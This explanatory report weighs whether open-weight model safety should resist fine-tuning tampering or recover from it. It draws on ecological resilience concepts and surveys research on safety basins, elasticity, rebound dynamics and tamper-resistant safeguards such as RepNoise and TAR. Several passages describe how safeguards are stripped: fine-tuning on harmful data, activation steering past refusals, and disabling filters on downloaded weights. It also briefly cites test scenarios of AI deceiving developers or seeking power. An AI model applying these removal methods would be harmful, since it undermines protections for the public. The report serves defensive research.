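# Should open-model safety aim to resist modification or to recover from it?

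## Open weights, modification, and the ecological terms resistance and recovery

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before publishing one, a developer usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who changes the model afterwards can weaken that training, on purpose or without noticing. Some researchers try to build safeguards that stay in place when the parameters change, while others expect some safety to be lost and look for ways to restore it with little effort. Ecologists similarly distinguish between an ecosystem that a fire or drought hardly alters and one that changes a great deal and then comes back. They call the first property resistance. They have several words for the second and have argued about them for fifty years.

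### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including dangerous instructions if its training text covered them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It adjusts the same weights in much the same way, but for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions or summarising medical notes.

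Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. The developer gathers harmful requests, pairs them with refusals or rewards the model for refusing, and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. The weights that produce refusals also contribute to the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so later training on something unrelated can disturb them. A safeguard is anything a developer builds into the weights to stop the model from giving dangerous help. This includes refusal training, keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has.

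Developers of closed models have more safeguards available to them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's interface, which lets the developer see who uses it and update, restrict or withdraw it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of the dangers hidden in open models, explains that such a provider can train the model to refuse, and can also put controls around it and set access rules that keep malicious users out. A common control is a filter, a second program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks whatever looks harmful.

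Open weights make the filter optional. The developer of a closed model runs both the model and the filter on its own machines, so users cannot reach the model without going through the filter. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable but valuable to release alongside a model. They are valuable because many people use open-weight models through a host, a company that runs the model for others on its own servers, and a host that leaves the filter on protects the people who use its service.

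Anyone can also change the weights themselves. Malicious actors can fine-tune a model for harmful uses or undo its earlier safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes how a user can, without changing the stored weights, alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while running, to get past refusals or draw out knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Tampering means any change to weights or activations that weakens safeguards, whether intended or not.

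At the end of 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the techniques for safeguarding open-weight models immature overall. It gave the example of removing concepts such as violence from a model's internal representation. This helps against some misuse, but people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that developers comprehensively test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed, even though a published model cannot be recalled.

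### Who changes the model, and why

Four parties handle an open-weight model. The original developer releases the weights, a modifier changes them to produce a derivative, a host distributes the derivative or runs it for others, and a user puts it to use. One person can hold several of these roles. The threats differ mainly in what the modifier wants and knows.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge summaries, tests it, and finds that it now answers requests it used to refuse. The hospital has weakened the model's safety by accident and is willing to spend resources to restore it. A second hospital does exactly the same training but runs no test. Its model has identical weights and the same loss of safety, but this careless modifier doesn't know that anything needs repair. A malicious user removes the safeguards deliberately and keeps the copy for private use, so nobody else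 is in a position to repair it. A malicious distributor also acts deliberately but passes the altered copy on, perhaps to people who would object if they knew.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* asks responsible developers to prepare for foreseeable accidents as well as adversaries, but evidence that people remove safeguards on purpose is easier to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* refers to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, thousands of copies carry labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (the community's word for a copy whose makers have stripped out its refusals), according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. A pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse, reported by CTC at West Point, found almost no guardrails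 left on such copies.

The thousands of derivatives openly labelled with terms such as "uncensored" are poor evidence about distributors who hide what they changed, and their number doesn't measure how many downloaders intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. These derivatives make the lack of skill less reassuring, because a malicious user can download a copy that somebody else has already altered.

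### Resistance and return in ecology

Much of the ecologists' vocabulary goes back to Holling (1973), who developed it partly from the example of the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on these trees, is usually very rare there because its natural enemies keep its numbers down. When several unusually dry years coincide with stands of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can control, kills most of the mature fir, and then collapses. Spruce and birch suffer less and gain ground, but young fir grows back and crowds them again until the next outbreak. Six outbreaks had occurred between the early 1700s and Holling's paper.

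Holling thought that asking whether such a forest is stable confused two properties. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as a measure of persistence, of how much change a system can absorb while the relationships within it stay the same. By these definitions the budworm forest has very low stability and very high resilience, and Holling held that its fluctuations are the reason it persists.

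He also compared the state of the system to a ball in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. Stability concerns the slopes near the bottom and how quickly the ball rolls back. Resilience concerns the size of the region from which the ball still returns and the height of the rim's lowest point above the bottom, because a ball that goes over the rim does not come back, however steep the bowl is.

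Eleven years later the ecologist Stuart Pimm reviewed the field and used the words differently. *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* (Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2016), which Pimm co-wrote, restates his definitions. Resistance is the ratio of a variable's value after a disturbance to its value before. Resilience is the rate at which the system returns to equilibrium, which ecologists often measure as a return time. Pimm's resilience is therefore roughly what Holling had called stability.

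Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, tried to settle the terminology by naming two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience assumes one equilibrium and measures both resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience allows for several equilibria and measures how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into another regime. Holling linked engineering resilience to engineers' wish for "fail-safe" design, and ecological resilience to a search for "safe-fail" design, in which systems survive a failure.

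His practical worry was that people can raise one while lowering the other. Spraying insecticide in the 1950s and 1960s kept the budworm down and the pulp mills supplied. But it also left larger and more uniform areas of forest moderately infested and vulnerable to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. He added that once a system has shifted to a different state, only deliberate management can bring the old one back, and even that may fail.

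Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 concepts and judged the general term "stability" too ambiguous to be useful. They reduced the collection to three properties: staying essentially unchanged, returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance, and persisting through time. They also asked anyone making a claim about stability to specify the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the spatial and temporal scales.

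Some ecologists treat resistance as part of resilience. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) list it as one of four aspects of resilience, along with how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, how close it is to that limit, and how it depends on what happens at larger and smaller scales. Applied work uses "resilience" more loosely. Fewer than a quarter of the wildfire studies reviewed in *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research* defined the term, and most of those that did used it to mean resistance and recovery together.

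| Source | Changing little under a disturbance | Returning afterwards | Lasting without becoming something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holling, 1973 | no separate term | stability | resilience |
| Pimm, 1984, as Donohue and colleagues restate him | resistance | resilience | persistence |
| Holling, 1996 | engineering resilience | engineering resilience | ecological resilience |
| Grimm and Wissel, 1997 | constancy | resilience | persistence |
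| Walker and colleagues, 2004 | resistance, an aspect of resilience | engineering resilience | resilience |

### Carrying the terms over to models

"Resilience" can mean almost any cell of that table, so "recovery" is the clearer word for models. Resistance is how little a model's safety changes under a given modification. Recovery is how much of the lost safety someone restores afterwards, and what that requires. Restoring it, by training or by editing the weights, is called re-alignment. Durability is how much further modification a safeguard or a repair survives, counted in training steps, data or money. It is the closest of these terms to Holling's ecological resilience, and it matters for the same reason. A safeguard may barely change under a short fine-tuning run but fail completely under a longer one, and a resistance score from the short run won't show how much fine-tuning it takes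 to make the safeguard fail.

Whether models have a tipping point is an empirical question. Donohue and colleagues accept that tipping points exist in some places in nature, but see no compelling argument that they must exist everywhere.

Grimm and Wissel's list applies to open models almost unchanged. A claim that a model is "resistant" means little until its author specifies which requests the model refuses, whether the claim covers one model or all its derivatives, what the starting point was, which modification was made, in how many copies, and over how long.

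The analogy fails in one important way, because a burnt forest regrows from seeds and seedlings already there, while a model that has lost its refusals will lack them until somebody trains it again. Further training may even return a repaired model toward its pretrained state, which is an undesirable form of resilience. Adaptability, which Walker and colleagues define as the capacity of the people in a system to manage its resilience, is a better term here than resilience. Their example is a lake that has turned murky with phosphorus. Managers can bind the phosphate chemically, which clears the water but leaves the lake as easy to foul as before, or they can change the farming around it so that the water is easier to keep clear. Re-alignment resembles the chemical treatment, and safeguards that withstand tampering resemble the change in farming. Both require somebody to do the work, which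 a malicious user has no wish to do.

AI safety research has already used the two ecological terms together. *R²AI*, a position paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), calls for AI that is both resistant and resilient, and cites Holling among its inspirations. It defines resistance as the capacity to withstand known threats, and resilience as the capacity to recover, adapt and improve after unforeseen ones. The proposed system has a fast model that screens inputs and outputs, a slower model that reasons about harder cases, and a "safety wind tunnel" in which a simulated attacker keeps probing both. If the system detects that its behaviour has crossed a red line, it is meant to halt its own progression, redefine its margin of safety and build a new verifiable checkpoint from components that are still trusted. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026 under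 the title *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*.

The paper by Sun and colleagues concerns AI systems in general, and its argument relies on an assumption that does not hold for open weights. They suppose that a system is safe at the start and that some mechanism turns any safe version into a safe next version. It follows by induction that every later version is safe. The induction is valid, but it depends on each update preserving safety, which is at least conceivable when one operator makes every update to one continuing system. With an open-weight model, each person who modifies it creates a separate successor. The original developer makes hardly any of these successors and cannot halt a copy on someone else's machine.

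### An invented example

In an invented example, two models, A and B, each refuse 95% of harmful requests on release. Both are fine-tuned on the same harmless data, then given the same amount of re-alignment in an attempt to repair them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on release | 95% | 95% |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | 60% | 85% |
| Refusals after repair | 92% | 86% |
| Resistance | 60/95 = 0.63 | 85/95 = 0.89 |
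| Recovery | 32/35 = 0.91 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

Resistance here is Pimm's ratio, the refusal rate after modification divided by the rate before it. Recovery is the share of the lost refusals that the repair restores. Model A lost 35 points and regained 32, while Model B lost 10 and regained 1. These definitions follow *Integrating Ecological and Engineering Concepts of Resilience in Microbial Communities*, which defines resistance as the degree to which a function stays at its starting level and resilience as the degree to which it returns to that level. The paper notes that a microbial system can be high in one and low in the other, and the two models show the same pattern.

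The scores can mislead. B's recovery of 0.10 looks very poor, yet B ends only 6 points behind A because it had little to regain. A model that lost nothing would have no recovery score at all. The resistance ratio also depends on what one counts. A keeps 63% of its safety when measured by refusals, but the number of harmful requests it answers rises eightfold, from 5 in a hundred to 40, compared with a threefold rise for B. The recovery ratio also leaves out the resources the repair takes and its speed, which is what Pimm's resilience measures. Donohue and colleagues found that stability is measured just as narrowly in ecology. Among 354 papers that measured it, 93% of the theoretical ones and 85% of the experimental and observational ones looked at a single facet.

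If nobody attempts a repair, B is safer, because it answers 15 harmful requests in a hundred and A answers 40. If everybody repairs, A is safer, with 8 against 14. Suppose that people repair a share *p* of each model's copies, and that every copy receives the same number of harmful requests. A then answers 40 − 32*p* in a hundred on average and B answers 15 − *p*, which are equal when *p* is 25/31, or about 0.81. On these numbers, the model that recovers well is the better one to release only if people repair more than about four copies in five. If people repair every copy, but late, A is safer only when the repair arrives within roughly the first fifth of the copy's working life.

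Even that makes A look safer than it is, since people with harmful requests will presumably seek out the unrepaired copies. B's lead can also mislead, because a refusal rate of 85% gives little protection against a user who keeps asking. If each attempt were independent, five tries would get at least one answer out of B about 56% of the time, compared with 92% for A and 23% for either model as released.

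The value of *p* depends on the threat. It is close to one for the hospital that tests its model and repairs it before use, and A is the better choice there. It is zero for a malicious user, and also for a careless modifier unless someone else who handles the copy, such as a host, runs the test that the modifier skipped.

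## Theory: the state to which a changed model returns

In Holling's picture of a ball in a bowl, stability depends on the bowl's slopes. Near the bottom, a displaced ball's distance from the lowest point usually shrinks like e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is larger in a steeper bowl. Ecologists use 1/λ as the return time.

A model's weights can be pictured as the position of a ball on a landscape. Safety training may create its own valley, in which case the model stays safe after small changes to its weights. Or it may only move the ball to a ledge above a much larger valley created by pretraining, in which case almost any change could start the model back toward answering every request. There is evidence for both possibilities.

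### A valley with a flat floor

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for the valley directly. The researchers added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each altered version with 80 harmful requests. Small changes left the refusals intact. Beyond a certain distance from the original weights, safety collapsed almost in a single step, while the models' general abilities declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues called the region within that distance the "safety basin" and found that fine-tuning leaves safety intact as long as the weights stay inside it.

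Nothing pushes the weights back toward the bottom of the safety basin, so it isn't stable in the way its valley shape suggests. Height in the basin is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. If somebody moves the weights halfway to the rim, they stay there. Fine-tuning does move the weights downhill, but on a different surface, the model's error on the new data. That surface may slope down across the rim of the safety basin.

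### Elasticity: training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an aligned model tends to slide back towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further. The paper calls this tendency "elasticity" and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability *p*, a coding scheme can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit if *p* is 1/2 and ten bits if *p* is 1/1024. Training a language model minimises the average number of bits per token, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The better a model has learned a dataset, the shorter the dataset's code, so the code's length can be used to measure learning.

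Ji and colleagues next represent each dataset as a tree. Every response is a path of zeros and ones from the root, and each node has the probability that a response passes through it. A model of finite size learns only the top layers, and a larger model learns more layers. When one model compresses several datasets together, the probability at each node is the average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size.

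Pretraining uses far more data than alignment. Let *k* be the volume of pretraining data divided by the volume of alignment data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, *k* is 1,000. Suppose the model is then fine-tuned on a small third dataset. By the theorem, as this dataset grows, the compression of the alignment data changes *k* times as fast as that of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end, with volume corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches both, so nearly all the stretching happens in the weaker alignment spring.

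The proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the probabilities in all the trees follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the model in the theorem compresses all the data together, so the order of training has no effect. If real models worked this way, alignment would not work at all. If the pretraining text refused a tenth of harmful requests and the alignment data refused all of them, an average weighted a thousand to one toward pretraining would give a refusal rate of 10.1%. Real models train on the refusals last and refuse nearly all harmful requests. The Llama 2 chat model that Peng and colleagues tested complied with about one of 520.

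Ji and colleagues also make a sign error. They define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. The sign does not affect the ratio of *k* to one, but it does affect the theorem's conclusion about whether fine-tuning harms alignment. The experiments are better evidence on that question than the theorem.

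Elasticity has two predicted effects. "Resistance" is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when a developer tries to align it. "Rebound" is an aligned model's tendency to revert under opposite training, and to revert faster the more deeply it was aligned. This meaning of "resistance" is nearly the reverse of the ecological one, because the model keeps the unsafe behaviour it had before alignment, so more resistance means less safety.

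### What the elasticity experiments found

Ji and colleagues tested for resistance to alignment in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They divided each of three fine-tuning datasets into three parts and saved a copy of the model after each part. They then trained earlier copies on text that later copies had written, and later copies on text from earlier ones. The second direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but some of the margins are tiny. In one comparison the losses are 0.1719 and 0.1721, and on the safety dataset the gap for the two Llama 2 models never reaches 0.015. The loss might also be lower only because earlier copies write more predictable text.

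The rebound tests are more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were either safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset or favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, dropped faster after a little negative training, and ended lower. The decline then slowed almost to a stop.

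The early drop was steeper in the larger of the Qwen models tested (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data. It also appeared in models trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so it is not limited to the loss of good behaviour.

However, unsafe examples push a model in the same direction as any pull from pretraining, so this design can't separate the two effects. Harmless data makes a better test. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model complied with none of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 67% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 68% with 5,000 samples. This matches the predicted fast drop in refusals followed by a plateau, but a plateau doesn't show what state the model has reached.

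*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far fine-tuned models end up from their pretrained and aligned versions. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions, and compared samples that call for large changes to the weights with samples that call for moderate ones. The large-change samples left Qwen 2.5 7B closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25, against 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B moved in the same direction, but much less. Even after the large-change samples, it was closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Bach and colleagues also tested whether these samples directly reverse the weight changes made by alignment. They found modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, in the final layer and none in the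 middle layers. Some harmless data therefore moves a model back toward its pretrained state, but only part of the way.

If changed models drift back toward their pretrained state, a developer could try to make that state safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. The resulting model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. After both models received the same further training, and with a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. The advantage also survived later fine-tuning on harmless data.

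These results are consistent with elasticity, because the pretrained state here was already the better-behaved one. Creating such a state may not require full retraining. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave 15.2% misalignment after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. But the scenarios were two-option questions about an AI's own conduct, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would refuse to help a user build a weapon.

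### A driving force and a rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, treat training as a process in time, which the compression argument leaves out. Their alignment score *S* is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Each small step of fine-tuning changes it by roughly

learning rate × *S*(1 − *S*) × (rebound force + driving force),

with the last two factors worked out at each position in the answer and then averaged. The driving force measures how much more the new training data resembles the model's aligned answers than its unaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers and on how far learning one answer affects another.

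In the simplest case, with one-token answers that don't affect each other, the rebound force is −*S* × *N*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *N*₋, where *N*₊ is the narrowness of the aligned answers and *N*₋ that of the unaligned ones. Narrowness is 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind and 0.1 if it spreads its answers evenly over ten. For example, if a model refuses 90% of the time (*S* = 0.9), always with the same answer, and spreads its harmful answers evenly over ten, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it also spreads its refusals evenly over ten answers, the force is −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

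Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained the models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, using 8,192 examples at each stage, and varied how long the safe training lasted. Every version quickly returned to its baseline, regardless of the length of the safe training. Bad behaviour was just as unstable. They also trained models on harmful advice, which made them broadly misaligned, and a few steps of training on good advice undid most of the damage.

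They also varied the refusals. Some models learned a single sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Others learned ten stock refusals, ordinary full answers, or answers in ten different styles. Among equally safe models, those with narrower training lost their safety faster, whether the fine-tuning data was harmless or unsafe. The result for harmless data matters more, because the driving force should be small in that case and most of the loss should come from the rebound.

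In a third stage of training, Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to within half a percentage point of the baseline and trained them on the safe answers again. Models whose first safety training had been longer relearned faster, so some effect of that training had evidently remained even though their behaviour no longer showed it. Gemma's average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 without safety training. In models that had been through safety training and then lost its effect on their behaviour, it was −1.152 if the original training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. Relearning works just as well for misbehaviour, so a model that has been trained out of it can return to it after a few steps of bad training.

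### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both accounts predict a fast early loss of safety, in either direction, but they disagree about the cause. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the volume of data, which implies that pretraining will always outweigh a thin layer of alignment. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the narrowness of what the model has learned. A developer who accepts the first account would add alignment data or change the pretraining data, while one who accepts the second would vary the refusals, which is far cheaper.

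They also differ on where the model ends up. In the elasticity theory, the model comes to rest at the pretrained state, but that state does not appear in the formula for the rebound force. In the simplest case, the force vanishes when *S* × *N*₊ equals (1 − *S*) × *N*₋, which is at even odds if both kinds of answer are equally narrow. That point need not be the pretrained model. The traces of earlier training are also a problem for the elasticity theory. Huang and colleagues consider them compatible with a pull toward pretraining, but note that such a pull does not explain them.

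The experimental results on the length of the first training are hard to reconcile. Ji and colleagues found that models with more positive training ended lower, whereas Huang and colleagues found that models returned to the same baseline however long they had been trained, and that longer-trained models were better placed to recover. The different training set-ups may explain the difference. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

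Most of these models are small, and film reviews are a stand-in for safety. Such experiments can establish the shape of the curve and show that the effect is a general feature of fine-tuning, but they can't establish how many steps a current model's safeguards would survive. Ji and colleagues did check a 72-billion-parameter model, but only on film reviews. Huang and colleagues started from lightly prepared base models, not finished products that had been through extensive safety training, and they say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale. Reversing a change of tone is also much easier than supplying missing knowledge, so neither account establishes how slowly a model learns something it never knew.

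The effect of model size is also unsettled. Ji and colleagues found that larger models rebound more strongly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights, as Peng and colleagues had found earlier. Both findings can be true, because changing weights at random is very different from fine-tuning on chosen data.

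### Storms, attackers and copies

One limit of the ecological analogy is that storms don't target a forest's weakest point, whereas an attacker can search for a model's. Chen and colleagues compared random changes to the weights with the most damaging change of the same size. They established with 99% confidence that, at the scale they tested, more than 90% of random directions left the safety score of Qwen 2.5 7B unchanged. In the most damaging direction, every ability they tested dropped abruptly in every model.

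Ordinary fine-tuning lies between these extremes, and training on harmful examples lies close to the cliff. Ten steps of such training collapsed the same Qwen model's safety but left its other abilities intact. *AsFT* (2025) describes a similarly lopsided basin, wide along the direction of alignment and narrow along harmful directions. How well a model resists random or accidental changes is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists someone who chooses the direction of change.

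The word "return" is also misleading, because a model, unlike a forest, does not recover by itself. Even the rebound force is part of a training step, so it has no effect when the learning rate is zero. If the new data exactly matched the model's own answers, the two forces would cancel. Elasticity describes what happens to safety while someone trains the model for another purpose, and it usually leads to the unsafe state.

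Repairing a model is closer to ecological restoration, in which people replant a hillside that would not recover alone. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that deliberately restored models were in a measurable safety basin again, so a repair can restore some tolerance of random change along with the refusals.

An open model also differs from a forest in that it exists as many separate copies. Trees that survive a fire seed the burnt ground next to them, but a safe copy of a model does nothing to repair an altered copy on another machine. Holling could judge the budworm forest as a whole, but the overall state of all copies is a poor measure of safety for open weights, because one unsafe copy is enough for the person who holds it, however many safe ones exist.

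### Whether any model returns to safety unaided

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report the nearest thing to an unaided return in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models everyday questions while pushing the models' activations toward an unrelated topic. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, even though the push continued. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the 70B model to watch for going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

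Here the model returned to the subject of the question, not to safety, and nobody had changed its weights. Self-correction is also not easy to train in. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of it made the model attempt more corrections, but they were no more successful. McKenzie and colleagues also cut the rate of self-correction by about a quarter by switching off 26 internal features, and anyone with the weights could do the same. They warn that the same behaviour could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

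The state that can still be recovered from a fine-tuned model tends to be the older one. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that the later layers of fine-tuned models still work with activations from the base model, and that combining these layers and activations can bring back base behaviour, including unwanted behaviour that alignment had removed. Restoring base behaviour in this way also requires someone to intervene.

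Accidental repair is a more realistic hope. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a few training steps on good advice undid most of the misalignment, so someone who modifies a model without considering safety might still restore some safety by training on ordinary, well-behaved data. But the baseline those models returned to had no safety training, and training on harmless data more often weakens refusals. Once someone has changed a model's weights, no published method appears to return it to safety without further training or editing.

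## Experiments on safeguards trained to withstand fine-tuning

Instead of relying on repairing a model after it has been changed, a developer can try to release weights that are harder to change. Since 2022, several teams have looked for weights from which training toward harmful behaviour is very slow or wrecks the model, while training for ordinary purposes still works. These defences have mostly done well in their designers' own tests but mostly done badly when other teams tested them.

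### Self-destructing models

A pretrained model gives a malicious user a head start, because it learns a new task from far fewer examples than a model with random weights would need. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes removing that head start for chosen harmful tasks and keeping it for everything else. The paper defines the head start, for a given amount of data, as the best score a user can reach starting from the released model minus the best score they can reach starting from random weights. If the difference is zero or less, the released model gives the user no advantage on that task.

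Their method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will respond to later training. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps. The method measures how well the attacker did, then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well. A second term in the objective preserves performance on a task the developer wants to keep.

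The test used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The goal was to keep the model good at recognising people's professions but make it useless for identifying their gender. The researchers first had to replace every pronoun with "they", because otherwise a model with random weights could learn the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, leaving BERT-tiny with almost no advantage to remove. After the safeguard training, the model was no better than random weights as a starting point for the gender task, whatever the amount of data, even though the attacker had 50 tries at finding good settings. Training against 16 simulated fine-tuning steps was enough to withstand attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older technique, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, had no effect.

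Henderson and colleagues present this method as a first step, warn against overconfidence, and expect attackers to find ways round some defences. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it.

### Representation noising

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) worked with chat models of up to 13 billion parameters. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and only bypasses it, which would explain why a little fine-tuning restores access to it. Their defence, RepNoise, uses a single training objective to keep the model's error low on harmless text, raise its error on harmful text, and push its activations on harmful text toward random noise in every layer, so that those activations carry as little information as possible.

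The paper also sets four conditions for a successful defence. An attack should need as many training steps as possible, which this report calls durability. The defence should leave the model's harmless abilities unchanged, and it should hold against harmful examples that the developer did not use. The model should also still learn harmless tasks about as easily as before, a condition that is easy to forget when the aim is to make a model hard to train.

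Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on up to 10,000 harmful examples and scored its answers with a classifier, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. The model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. Raising the error on harmful text without adding RepNoise's noise helped only against the weakest attacks. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals didn't help, and those models ended between 0.74 and 0.76.

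### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) returned to simulated attacks, this time with a larger model of 8 billion parameters. They used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to keep a model from giving out knowledge related to weapons.

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to withstand tampering. For weapons knowledge, training pushes the model's activations on each word or word fragment of the dangerous text toward a fixed random direction assigned to that word or fragment. For refusals, the method starts with a model that already refuses.

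The second stage has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on dangerous text. The outer loop calculates which change to the attacked model's weights would make it safer, then applies that change to the weights from before the attack. For example, if the attack moves one weight from 1.0 to 1.3, TAR finds the change that would improve safety at 1.3 and applies it at 1.0. This is an approximation because it ignores how a different starting point would have changed the attack's path. Calculating the exact effect would require tracing every step of the attack backwards, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights.

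To save computing time, TAR also treats points along a single 64-step attack as if they were separate attacks of different lengths. The defender repeats the whole procedure 750 times, and minimises

λ₁ × (tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (retention loss before it).

The retention loss protects the model's ordinary abilities. It is the sum of the model's error on harmless text and the squared distance between its current activations on that text and those after the first stage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the trade-off between resistance and usefulness. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

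The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, as Henderson and colleagues had done, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions. If a model chooses among four possible next words and gives one a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each word 25%, it is guessing blindly, and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four words. When the model was trained to maximise entropy, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps. They describe their aim as keeping the attacker's error high and flat, whereas the earlier method had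 only raised its starting point.

### The designers' results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version and 24 on each of the others, most of them 500 steps long. For comparison, they also attacked RMU, an earlier unlearning method included in the table below. General knowledge is the score on a broad test of school and university subjects, excluding those close to the blocked one.

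| Accuracy, % | Undefended | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

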